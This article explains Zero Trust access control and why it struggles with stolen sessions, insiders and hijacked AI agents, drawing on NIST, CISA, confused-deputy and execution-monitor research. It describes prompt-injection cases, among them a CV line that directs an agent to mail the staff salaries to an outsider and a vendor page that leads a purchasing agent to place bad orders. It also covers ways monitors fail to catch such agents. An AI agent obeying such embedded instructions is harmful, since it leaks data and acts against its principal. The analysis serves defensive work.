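# Zero Trust security and its limits against threats inside authenticated sessions

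## How Zero Trust decides on access, and what happens after it says yes

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security in which no user, device or program gets access to a resource because of where it is on a network. A clerk at head office faces the same checks as a clerk on hotel Wi-Fi, and the system decides separately on access to each resource, such as a file store, a payroll application or a printer. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the reference description, and later guides and reviews have kept its vocabulary. It uses "subject" for any person, application or other program that requests access.

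Much of Zero Trust's design is about keeping out subjects that should not have access. Threats are harder to stop when they come through valid credentials, as with a thief using somebody's login, an employee with bad intentions, or an AI program that has taken instructions from the wrong source. How much Zero Trust helps in these cases depends on what the system checks before granting access and what the subject can do afterward.

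### From the perimeter to Zero Trust

The older model put the defences at the edge of an organisation's private network. A firewall (a device that passes or blocks traffic according to rules) connected the network to the internet, and the organisation treated whatever was inside as safe. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, compare this to a castle with one guarded drawbridge, where anyone who gets across has ready access to everything within the walls. Once the network had admitted a user, it could trust them until the connection ended, according to a literature review by Gambo and Almulhem (2025), *Zero Trust Architecture*.

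An intruder who took over one machine could therefore move on to others, which security engineers call lateral movement. The firewall did little to stop this, because traffic between internal machines never had to cross the boundary. The internal machines were also often poorly secured. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes the arrangement as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center" and reports that a sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs found more than 300 with at least one known security hole.

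Cheswick meant that as a warning. In *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, a history that draws on archives and interviews, Spencer and Pizio (2023) correct later writers who sometimes imply that the early designers trusted the perimeter. The perimeter appealed to people partly because nobody could keep thousands of differing machines well configured, and a single entry point at least looked manageable. In time the entry point became unmanageable too. Paul Simmonds, a security chief they interviewed, recalled that AstraZeneca in the 1990s had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and some 2,500 undocumented firewall rules.

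Simmonds helped found the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs that formed in 2003 and began publicising its case in 2004. In its 2007 principles, the group wrote that systems and data would have to protect themselves, and that an asset is generally easier to protect when the protection is closer to it. The name Zero Trust came from Kindervag (2010), an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who told companies in *No More Chewy Centers* to treat all network traffic as untrusted, restrict users to what their jobs need, and inspect and log all traffic. Google rebuilt its corporate network along similar lines under the name BeyondCorp, which Ward and Beyer described in 2014 while the migration was still under way. NIST published its document in August 2020, and in May 2021 a presidential order gave the heads of US federal agencies 60 days to plan a move to Zero Trust. NIST later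 worked with 24 collaborators on 19 example builds for a practice guide that still follows the 2020 model.

Kindervag's leading example was Philip Cummings, who had valid access through his help-desk job at a company that supplied software for credit bureaus. He could access all the client passwords and subscription codes, and a crime syndicate offered him $60 for each credit report. Cummings left the company in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed for his partners kept downloading reports until 2002, when Ford Motor Credit, a customer of one of the bureaus, noticed the bills and a series of complaints. The US government estimated that about 30,000 identities were stolen. Withdrawing trust from the internal network would probably have changed little, since the codes were valid. Kindervag's other recommendations, giving each help-desk worker access to fewer passwords and monitoring the traffic,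 seem more relevant.

### One request, step by step

For example, a personnel officer at a government agency might want to open the staff records database from an agency laptop. Authentication checks that a subject is who or what it claims to be. The officer gives a password and a second factor, such as a one-time code, and the laptop proves its identity with a digital certificate. Authorisation determines which actions an authenticated subject may take on which resources. The officer might be allowed to read and edit her own department's records, but not to delete them or open the payroll system. This limit follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a subject only the permissions its task needs.

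Rose and colleagues divide access control between two components. The policy decision point grants, denies or revokes access. Within it, a policy engine makes the decision and a policy administrator carries it out. The policy enforcement point sits in the path of the request and lets it through or stops it. Their typical scenario is a laptop connecting to a human resources database.

1. A small program on the laptop picks up the officer's request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
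2. The policy engine collects its inputs. These include the request itself, with details such as the version of the operating system; the officer's account, attributes and privileges; the laptop's present state, for comparison with what the agency has on file; the minimum requirements that the owners of the database have set; and intelligence about current attacks. The engine runs these through its trust algorithm, reaches a decision and logs it.
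3. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator generates whatever token or credential the session needs. It then configures a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database, which may involve an address, a port number and a session key.
4. The program on the laptop and the gateway, which together form the enforcement point in this layout, open an encrypted connection, and the records begin to flow.
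5. The enforcement point monitors the connection. The policy administrator has it closed when the work is complete, or earlier if the session times out, the officer fails to reauthenticate, or a security alert comes in.

Access decisions travel over the control plane, a channel separate from the one that carries data, so that an ordinary laptop cannot address the policy engine directly. The database should accept only connections that come through an enforcement point.

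### What later requests carry

The officer does not log in again for every record. A session is the period after a successful check during which the system accepts a subject's requests without a fresh login. A token usually ties those requests to the earlier check. It is a piece of data that the system issues after authentication and that the subject's software presents with each request. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so it shows that somebody passed the check but not that the same person is sending the current request.

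Ward and Beyer give the sequence for a Google application in which engineers review code. The first request reaches an access proxy, which plays the part of the enforcement point, and the laptop supplies its certificate. The proxy does not recognise the user and redirects to a central login page. There the engineer enters a password and second factor, receives a short-lived token, and returns to the proxy. From then on the proxy has a certificate that identifies the device and a token that identifies the person, and it runs four checks on every request:

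- the user belongs to the engineering group;
- the user has a sufficient trust level;
- the device is a managed one in good standing;
- the device has a sufficient trust level.

If any of them fails, the proxy denies the request.

These repeated checks can end access in the middle of a session, because Google updates its staff database when people change jobs or leave, and lowers the trust level of a device that misses its software updates. A thief who copied the token but not the certificate should also fail, since the design calls for both. But every check tests the same four things, and none of them establishes that the person at the keyboard is still the one who signed in, or why that person wants a particular file.

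Zero Trust's slogan is "never trust, always verify", but sources differ on how often an organisation must repeat its checks. Gambo and Almulhem write that Zero Trust verifies identity throughout the communication instead of once for the whole session. The NIST document by Rose and colleagues is less strict. It defines the goal as accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request, yet its third principle grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated "sometime recently". Local policy determines whether users must reauthenticate after a set time, when they request a new resource, or when unusual activity is detected, and it must balance security against usability and cost. The document is firmer that approval for one resource must not carry over automatically to another. Two agencies could plausibly both claim to follow it even if one rechecked the officer at every record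 and the other did so once a morning.

### The implicit trust zone

Rose and colleagues call the area behind an access check the implicit trust zone. Everything in it is trusted at least to the level that the last check required. They compare it to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix with employees and aircrew near the boarding gates, all of them presumed safe. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have passed it. A perimeter network is like one large boarding area, and Zero Trust moves the checkpoints closer to the individual gates to make the space behind each as small as possible.

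The space behind the personnel database's gateway always contains at least the database itself, and how much the officer can do there depends on how finely the rules divide it. Google's engine can separate actions inside a single application, so that viewing an entry in the bug tracker has looser requirements than updating one. Many older systems don't allow rules this precise. For a legacy database that cannot communicate with a gateway of its own, Rose and colleagues describe a layout with one gateway at the edge of a whole data centre. They acknowledge that this layout may not protect each resource individually and may let subjects see resources they have no right to open. Another layout uses a web portal and needs no special software on the laptop, which suits staff who bring their own devices. However, the agency can then examine a device only while it is connected, and may miss an infection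 that a permanently installed program would have caught.

A session is like the boarding area, except that trust extends over a period of time instead of a physical space. Between evaluations, the system treats every request that arrives with the token according to the last evaluation. More frequent evaluations shorten this period, just as moving gateways closer to resources shrinks the trusted area, but also cause delays and repeated logins. Neither change affects an action that the rules permit at the moment of the check.

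### How the policy engine weighs a request

The policy decision point uses a trust algorithm to turn identity, device, history and other inputs into a decision. NIST does not prescribe a particular algorithm, and the weighting may be a vendor's proprietary method. Rose and colleagues distinguish the possible designs in two ways.

A criteria-based algorithm lists conditions for each resource and grants access only if all of them hold. A score-based algorithm gives every input a value, weights the values, and compares the resulting confidence level with a threshold for that resource. In the simplest version the engine grants access when

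w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

where each x is the reading from one data source, each w is the weight that the organisation attaches to that source, and T is the threshold. (Rose and colleagues fix no formula; a weighted sum is merely the most obvious one.) Below the threshold the engine may refuse, or it may reduce the privileges, so that the officer can read a file but not change it.

Suppose the officer's laptop lacks last week's security update. A criteria-based rule that requires current software locks her out, but a score-based system can still admit her if she uses strong authentication from a familiar location. That flexibility also helps an intruder who has a valid token and a healthy laptop, because one odd reading among many good ones may not pull the total below the threshold. Google's design combines the two approaches by using rules and heuristics to infer a trust level for each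 user and device, then making a sufficient level one of several conditions that must all hold.

The algorithms also differ in whether they consider a subject's recent history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request on its own, which is quick, but Rose and colleagues accept that an attack can go undetected if it stays within the subject's allowed role. A contextual algorithm includes recent history, so a personnel officer who suddenly opens several times her usual number of records may trigger an alert or a request for further proof of identity. This requires the engine to keep information about every subject and the enforcement points to report behaviour to it. Rose and colleagues recommend contextual algorithms as the ideal but acknowledge that an organisation's existing infrastructure may not support them. They also expect a period of tuning after any Zero Trust system goes live, during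 which misconfigured rules will deny access to people who should have it.

An algorithm can use a score or a list of criteria, and either can include the subject's history or ignore it. For a threat with valid credentials, the use of history probably matters more than the choice between a score and criteria. Account attributes and device state describe the subject when it requests access, but only a record of past requests gives the engine much information about what the subject is doing after access is granted.

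### Three threats behind valid credentials

Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials and insiders among the threats that persist under Zero Trust. One form of credential theft is session theft, in which an attacker obtains the officer's token after she has logged in, perhaps through malicious software on her laptop, and presents it in her place. In 1990, AT&T made remote users answer a random challenge with a calculator-sized encryption device, a demanding check for its day, but Cheswick still cautioned that the connection "could be stolen after login is complete". In the officer's case, the access system receives a valid token from an account in the right department, with a request for records that the account may open. Its log accurately records who signed in, but that login no longer establishes who is sending the request. An unfamiliar machine or a new location may reveal the thief,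 though an attacker who works from the officer's own laptop leaves fewer such traces.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Kindervag gives the example of Cynthia Whitehead, a branch manager at the staffing company Randstad, who reactivated more than a dozen former employees in the company's data system, entered false assignments for them and collected their wages, about $300,000 over three years. In a case like this, the user's credentials are genuine and the action falls within their role, so authentication and authorisation both succeed. The problem is the user's purpose, which a login cannot check, and perhaps also permissions that let one person both reinstate a worker and arrange the pay. In 2007 the Jericho Forum had called for segregation of duties around valuable assets, including for administrators.

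The third threat requires an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools such as database queries and e-mail. The officer might use one to sort job applications and update staff records, relying on delegation, which means passing some of her own authority to the agent. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI agent reads that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. One applicant's CV, for instance, could contain a line telling the agent to look up the whole department's salaries and mail them to an outside address. An agent that complies is a hijacked agent, which keeps its valid credentials but acts for the attacker. The access system receives a query that the officer was entitled to delegate, from a known agent with an unexpired token. Nobody has stolen a credential and the officer is honest, but the agent is following instructions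 that an attacker put in a file it was allowed to read.

NIST's framework can treat an agent as a subject, since Rose and colleagues count applications and other non-human entities among those that request access. NIST staff have recently written about agents specifically. Fisher (2026) argues in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues NIST's series on the identity, authentication and authorisation of agents. A separate identity for each agent would let an agency distinguish the agent's actions from the officer's and withdraw the agent's access without affecting hers. It would not by itself show whose instructions the agent is following at a given moment.

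Requiring a fresh login stops a thief who holds only a token. The insider passes because she is who she claims to be. The hijacked agent also passes if it can present its own credential. If the system asks the officer for approval, she may well give it without knowing about the line in the CV.

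## What the official designs protect against and what they concede

Government design documents give the fullest account of what Zero Trust is for. They also describe weaknesses the designers already knew about, but they do not measure whether the design works. For NIST's 2020 document, Rose and colleagues surveyed vendors' products and concluded that the technology was not yet mature enough for widespread adoption. They left the question of how to measure the success of Zero Trust against older strategies to later research. When they write that Zero Trust prevents something, they mean that a well-built system should prevent it. The weaknesses they concede probably deserve more weight than the benefits they claim, because an agency has little reason to invent faults in a design it recommends.

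### What a stolen account can still open

Under Zero Trust, being on the internal network does not by itself grant access to anything, so an attacker must first take over an account or a device. Rose and colleagues expect the system to then keep a compromised account away from resources outside "its normal purview or access patterns". For example, a thief with a human resources employee's login should not get into the payroll system. They concede that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach anything the account has permission to access. In their example, someone who holds both the credentials and the work laptop of a human resources employee may still open the employee database.

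They also write that Zero Trust "prevents any compromised accounts or assets from moving laterally throughout the network", which goes further than their reason, that the system will keep refusing resources the account is not authorised to use. An account authorised on forty servers can still move among them. The protection depends on how narrowly the organisation sets its permissions, and the design cannot guarantee that they are narrow.

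Narrow permissions also change which accounts attackers target. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts that already have access to what they want, and note that a thief after money may value a payments account as highly as an administrator's. An intruder could identify those accounts from the tool that stores the access rules, so that tool needs strict protection. Administrators who can edit the policy engine's rules are harder to guard against, because they can change what the system permits. The recommended safeguard is to log and audit every change, which may expose a dishonest administrator afterwards but does not prevent the change.

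The main defence against misuse within an account's permissions is a contextual trust algorithm, which considers a subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and triggers an alert when the number suddenly exceeds 100. Their other examples are requests outside business hours and an accountant who logs in at night from an unfamiliar place. They write that such an algorithm can also mitigate an attacker who stays close to a normal set of requests, but all their examples are departures from the norm. A dishonest employee could copy the 25 records she opened each day without setting off that alert, and would have 500 after twenty working days.

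### Tricked software and attackers who adapt

The 2020 document already describes how an agent could be hijacked. Rose and colleagues discuss AI and other software agents that manage network security, sometimes in place of a human administrator, so their subject is narrower than the office assistants that organisations now deploy. They warn that an attacker who can interact with such an agent might trick it into granting wider access or performing a task the attacker has no privilege to perform. They list theft of the agent's credentials as a separate risk. An agent may be easier to impersonate than a person because it might authenticate with only an API key (a fixed string that identifies a program), while an administrator would need a second factor.

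How these agents should authenticate was "an open issue" in 2020. Better authentication would make impersonation harder, but it would do little to stop an attacker from tricking an agent, since the tricked agent presents its own genuine credential. Rose and colleagues recommend regular retuning for agents that mistake harmless activity for an attack, or the reverse. They propose no remedy specific to agents that an attacker has tricked.

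In an appendix on gaps in knowledge, Rose and colleagues leave open how attackers will respond to Zero Trust, but they offer two guesses. Attackers may put more effort into phishing and other deception aimed at second factors, or they may attack business processes that an organisation has not yet converted and use those as a foothold. Both guesses concern how an attacker gets in. Rose and colleagues list what a successful compromise looks like inside a Zero Trust organisation as a matter for research. This is a large gap because the design assumes an attacker is already present.

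### CISA's five pillars and four cases

CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, turns NIST's principles into a plan that federal agencies can follow. It divides the work into five pillars:

- identity, which covers people and also programs that hold accounts;
- devices, from laptops and printers to virtual machines;
- networks;
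- applications and workloads, meaning programs and services wherever they run;
- data.

Monitoring, automation and governance apply across all five pillars. CISA describes four stages for each pillar (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal) and presents the model as a general guide rather than a strict set of requirements.

Protection against threats inside a session depends heavily on an agency's stage. An agency at the Advanced stage begins to use phishing-resistant login, which a fake website cannot capture and reuse. Only an agency at the Optimal stage validates identity continuously, "not just when access is initially granted", and considers behaviour and usage patterns when deciding on access to applications. An agency could therefore make real progress through the model and still check identity mainly at login.

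The table shows how the pillars apply to four cases at an agency assumed to be at the Optimal stage. CISA doesn't publish ratings like these, so the entries are inferences from the functions it lists.

| Pillar | Token replayed from another machine | Intruder on the user's own device | Insider | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Stops the thief at the next identity check | Little help, since the user passes the check | No help at login; odd activity may raise an alert | No help at login; odd activity may raise an alert |
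| Devices | Stops the thief if each request must prove its device | Helps if monitoring finds the intruder's software | No help, since the device is healthy | Little help, since the agent's software is unaltered |
| Networks | Little help with the first request; limits spread | Limits spread to other systems | Limits reach to systems the job needs | Limits which systems the agent can contact |
| Applications and workloads | Limits the thief to the user's permitted actions; odd usage may end access | Limits the intruder to the user's permitted actions; odd usage may end access | Limits actions to the job; odd usage may end access | Limits actions to those delegated; odd usage may end access |
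| Data | May block bulk copying | May block bulk copying | May block copying, but not false entries | May block a leak that looks like one |

The identity pillar protects less against a replayed token than its emphasis on strong login suggests, because an attacker who has the token doesn't need to pass the phishing-resistant check until the system next requires it. Even a system that authenticates users "continuously" has to do so at intervals, since they can't touch a security key before every click.

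An intruder on the officer's laptop can keep their access even after the officer logs in again. If the system asks for the second factor again, the officer supplies it and the session continues for both of them. Frequent checks can even help the intruder, who only has to wait for the officer to pass the next one.

In the devices pillar, protection depends largely on when the agency checks the device. At CISA's Advanced stage, the agency considers verified information about a device when it first grants access to a resource, so a token that a thief replays later could escape the check. At the Optimal stage, the agency uses real-time risk analysis, but this helps only if the system can identify which machine sent each request, as Google's design does by pairing the token with a device certificate. The pillar also includes monitoring that may find the malicious program used by the intruder on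 the laptop. It offers nothing comparable for the hijacked agent, because a line of text in a CV is not malicious software and the agent's program, settings and host machine remain as the agency approved them.

The controls in the networks row are weak against a replayed token, partly by design. At the Optimal stage, CISA wants agencies to make applications available over open public networks where appropriate so that authorised staff can work from anywhere, which also lets a thief send requests from anywhere. Dividing the network into small segments still limits what the thief can reach next. It could also stop the officer's agent from contacting a payroll server that it doesn't need for its work. It would help less if the agent emailed salaries to an outsider, because an agent that corresponds with applicants needs the mail service.

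For data, the Optimal stage includes tools that dynamically block suspected theft of information. These tools address copying, but Cynthia Whitehead, the Randstad branch manager, entered false data into the company's system without taking any out, using functions her job allowed her to use.

Many of the model's more promising entries depend on recognising unusual behaviour, but it gives little guidance on how to do this. CISA lists behaviour-based analytics as a feature of an Optimal identity pillar, yet places the broad use of behaviour analytics and advice on how best to use machine learning outside the model's scope. It gives no method or error rate. Its stated aim for identity is access to "the right resources at the right time for the right purpose", but the functions that follow deal with resources and time much more than with purpose.

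### Whether the specification or its implementation is at fault

A defender of NIST's specification can answer that the table describes incomplete implementations. The sixth tenet calls for "continually reevaluating trust in ongoing communication", and the fourth allows policy to consider measured deviations from a subject's observed usage patterns. Rose and colleagues also warn against treating every request after a successful login as equally valid. On this reading, an organisation that authenticates its staff at login but does not reassess them during the session has not implemented the specification.

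The wording of the tenets supports this defence only in part. Under the fourth tenet, policy "may include" behavioural attributes. The sixth provides only for "possible" reauthentication, consistent with the third's "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues present all seven tenets as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully implement. An organisation can therefore leave behaviour out of its access decisions and still claim, with some justification, to follow the specification.

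*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes a different criticism. It reviews about 80 sources on how organisations identify AI agents and argues that every current mechanism authenticates an agent's "container" but not its "content". The container is a token, a certificate or a signed description of the agent. The content is the model that produces its behaviour, the standing instructions that define its job, and the intent behind its next action. A hijacked agent passes every cryptographic check because its container has not changed.

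Otsuka and colleagues reason from how the mechanisms work and do not measure how often hijacking happens or succeeds. Their argument seems right as a claim about authentication, but it also applies to human insiders. The difference is that an outsider can redirect an agent more easily. A crime syndicate had to find and pay Philip Cummings, the help-desk worker, whereas the attacker in the CV example only has to submit a job application.

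The criticism also does not apply to all of Zero Trust, because the tenets cover more than authentication. A contextual algorithm examines what a subject does, which can give some indirect evidence that the subject's aims have changed. Otsuka and colleagues accept that monitoring may detect anomalies that suggest hijacking, but object that an agent can follow every behavioural rule while pursuing the wrong objective. They leave open whether any technical mechanism could prove intent.

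Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude that enforcement should move from access to action. In their constructed example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent may check stock, compare quotes and place orders worth up to 50,000 rupees. An instruction on a vendor's catalogue page leads it to place forty bad orders. Every access is authorised, since the agent's identity is valid, its role permits the orders, the time falls within business hours and its risk score is unremarkable. They would put the enforcement point between the agent and each of its tools, where it would check, among other things, the source of the instruction behind an action.

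They overstate the contrast with NIST. They write that the 2020 document describes subjects as users and devices, but in it Rose and colleagues expressly include applications and other non-human entities. The tenets also cover actions to some extent, since a policy can let a subject read a file but not write to it. The example also assumes an unremarkable risk score. A contextual algorithm might well detect a run of forty unusual orders, although it would be less likely to catch the first.

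Even so, the example identifies something that the tenets do not mention, which is who wrote the instruction that led to the request. None of the inputs that Rose and colleagues list for a decision records this. Their list of attributes is open-ended, so an organisation could add it without departing from the tenets, but they do not tell organisations to do so. An enforcement point in front of a database would have to get this information from the software that runs the agent, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who compromised that software could make it report falsely. They also concede that a policy that judges actions one at a time can miss a harmful series of permitted actions.

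A faithful implementation of the tenets would therefore protect considerably against replayed tokens and misuse that looks unusual. The specification does not use the source of an instruction as an input, which probably matters for hijacked agents. Knowing the source would not help with an insider, because the instruction comes from the authorised person. Limits on transaction value or a requirement for a second person's approval could still restrain an insider.

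### NIST's work on agents and the guidance so far

NIST's catalogue still lists the August 2020 document by Rose and colleagues as final while NIST works out what to add for agents. The current US practice guide for organisations that want to build a zero trust system is *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues, who include staff of suppliers such as Appgate and Amazon Web Services. Its example builds are evidence that existing products can work together, but it would take an attack to show whether those products stop an intruder with a valid token.

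On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which names hijacking as a risk and cites least privilege and Zero Trust among the measures that organisations have begun to apply. NIST asks whether some established security practices may be inappropriate for agents, and how far organisations can undo an agent's unwanted actions. It also raises a possibility outside the table's four cases, in which nobody has compromised the model but it pursues an objective its owner did not intend. Most of the table's entries for the hijacked agent would apply there too, since that agent would also hold valid credentials and run on approved software.

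On 5 February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations from commercial products, followed with a concept paper. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, with the 2020 Zero Trust document among the guidelines. The project would cover agents that an organisation runs itself for office work, security or software development, but would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The officer's agent for sorting applications seems to fall within this scope, because the agency runs it even though strangers write the CVs.

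Much of the paper consists of questions to the public, and several concern the weak entries in the table. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. This is a problem for Zero Trust, which relies on narrow permissions to contain a compromised account. An organisation that cannot list the necessary actions may give the agent too many permissions, or interrupt its work with requests for more. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether its user is authorised to see the combined answer. Another question is "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?"

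NIST's staff ask what would prevent prompt injection and what would limit the damage after it occurs, which suggests that they do not expect prevention to be complete. One proposed area of work is tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, and using that record to decide what the agent may do. This record is close to the input that Darapaneni and colleagues find missing, so NIST's staff appear to regard that input as a plausible addition to current practice.

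The paper drew more than 600 formal responses before comments closed on 2 April, according to the abstract of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. The talk, scheduled for 10 November, was to explain how the responses had shaped a project to demonstrate how agents can be identified, authenticated and authorised. The abstract still calls that project "planned", nine months after the concept paper.

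On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement warns of privilege escalation, in which a subject gains more permissions than anyone meant it to have, and of emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability. Escalation is the most familiar of these to a Zero Trust designer, because it breaks a limit that an enforcement point can enforce. However, an agent can misuse the permissions it already has without escalating them.

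Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued more specific controls in October 2025. Otsuka and colleagues report that these require organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, authenticate each one with short-lived tokens, and prevent agents from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. These rules would make agents harder to impersonate and limit how far a hijacked agent could spread its authority. But a registered agent with a valid token could still follow the instruction in the CV. A companion discussion paper from Singapore describes agent identity and delegation as unresolved and calls for research on standard protocols.

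## Theory: why permitted actions do not reveal who or what is behind them

An agent that follows an instruction hidden in a CV is using permissions it legitimately holds. Engineers encountered the same problem in ordinary software about half a century ago at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how it arose and why checking the program's identity could not have prevented it.

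### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare's engineers let it write to files in its own directory, where the statistics file was kept. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave that name to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

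Stronger authentication would have changed nothing, because the program was the genuine compiler and had permission to write there. An access list, which records who may use each file, could have kept the compiler out of the billing file but not the statistics file, which the compiler had to write and a customer could name just as easily.

Hardy also rejects the obvious fixes to the compiler. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse files in its own directory either, since some people had legitimate access to them. A list of sensitive file names would need updating whenever someone created a new one. The operating system's rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a working program.

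Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between the two. With it, the compiler could have asked to open the billing file on the customer's authority, and the request would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the permissions involved did not concern files.

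His preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Because each reference carries its own permission, the system no longer has to work out whose permission applies to a name.

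### Agents as deputies

The agent that sorts job applications resembles the compiler. The applicant, like the Tymshare customer, has little authority but supplies input to a program that has more. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists the confused deputy first among its threats and summarises it as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It proposes making every agent's authority cryptographically traceable to a human grant. This would help an investigator, but the query for the department's salaries would trace back correctly to the officer, who did delegate that authority.

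Limiting an agent to its user's permissions can stop some confused deputy attacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the attack as one where the agent is allowed to open a resource but the user who gave the command is not. Its example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent has administrative access to the personnel database. With only the employee's permissions, the agent could not open the database. The limit does not help with the CV, because the officer is allowed to read the salaries. The person without permission is the applicant, and the access system has no record of him or her.

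Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that the ambiguity differs from that in Hardy's case. It was unclear which of two principals the compiler was serving at a given moment, whereas with an agent it is unclear what its principal intended. An agent cannot reliably distinguish the user's request from instructions in the material the user asked it to read. Hardy mentions a related problem that may be a closer match, the Trojan horse, in which a program misuses the authority a user gives it by running it.

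Capabilities still help a good deal. The officer could give the agent one capability to read the folder of applications and another to write a shortlist. Even if the agent then followed the line in the CV about salaries, it would have no capability to open them. This is least privilege applied to a single task, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack.

Capabilities help less when the task itself requires a dangerous combination of them. If an agent must read salaries to prepare offers and send mail to applicants, it has to hold both capabilities, and the capabilities themselves don't prevent it from using them together. Hardy's compiler avoided this problem because its programmers had decided in advance which piece of code used which capability. An agent chooses as it works, and text it has just read can influence its choice. Researchers who build agents around capabilities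 therefore also have to control how data moves between tools.

### What an execution monitor can enforce

Another approach is to observe a program's steps one at a time and halt the program before it takes a forbidden step. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) calls this execution monitoring and works out which rules it can enforce. Firewalls and operating system access controls work this way, as does a Zero Trust enforcement point that decides from the requests passing through it.

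Let σ be the sequence of steps in one run. The monitor applies a test P(σ), and a program complies with the policy if each of its runs passes the test on its own. Schneider adds two conditions. The monitor cannot base a decision on future steps, so if the beginning of a run is unacceptable, no later step can make the run acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control qualifies because the bad thing is an attempt at an operation that the subject has no right to perform.

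P depends only on σ, so intent affects the decision only if it changes σ. If an honest officer and a thief produce the same σ, the monitor either allows both or stops both. More memory or computing power doesn't change this. A contextual trust algorithm makes σ longer, perhaps covering several weeks, but its decision still depends only on what the system recorded.

The designer decides what counts as a step, since Schneider's argument also works if the steps are memory accesses, method calls or database requests. If the software that runs an agent labeled every request with the document that prompted it, the officer's query and the applicant's would no longer be the same sequence. The result limits what can be judged from the existing log, but because it concerns runs that look identical to the monitor, it is also a reason to record more about each action.

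It also does not affect policies on the actions themselves. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it refuses a send in the second. A similar rule for the officer's agent would forbid outside mail once the agent had opened a salary record. This rule would stop the attack in the CV without the monitor having to judge who wrote the instruction.

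The rule would also block an honest e-mail to an applicant about a job offer if the agent had looked up the salary. Schneider notes more generally that a stricter policy remains enforceable but can forbid runs that did no harm. Someone also has to identify every way of sending a message, and he warns that some may lie deep inside the system. For example, an agent could disclose a salary in a calendar invitation instead of an e-mail.

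Such a monitor cannot enforce limits on information flow exactly. Whether a message reveals a salary depends partly on what the message would have contained if the salary had been different, and a single run does not show that. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this to agents. It classes the guardrails that check an agent's actions as execution monitors in Schneider's sense, and holds that they cannot detect any purpose that can only be defined by comparing several runs. Designers can still block the flow with a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending mail after reading.

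Later researchers relaxed several of Schneider's assumptions. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker enlarged the class of enforceable policies in 2005 with monitors that can suppress an action and reinsert it later, instead of only halting the program. Such a monitor could hold the agent's e-mail until a second person had approved it. Basin et al. (2012) separate the actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. For example, a gateway can refuse a query but cannot stop time from passing. These extensions give a monitor better ways to respond, but it still cannot determine which of two identical sequences came from the thief.

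*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) makes a stronger claim about agents, which should be treated with more caution. It proves that the output of rule checks on individual actions cannot show whether an agent has stayed within the behaviour expected when its owner approved it. The proof assumes that every check judges actions one by one against fixed rules. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement system known to him meets this assumption, but Schneider's two-state monitor and NIST's contextual algorithm do not.

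In one of Fernandez's simulations, an agent's use of low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26% of its actions, but the rule checks reported no violations because the agent had no access to the forbidden tools. Comparing the agent's behaviour with a stored record of its early behaviour did detect the change. Across his experiments, this method took between 9 and 258 steps to detect drift. These results support keeping a baseline, but the comparison cannot distinguish a hijacked agent from one whose owner has given it new work.

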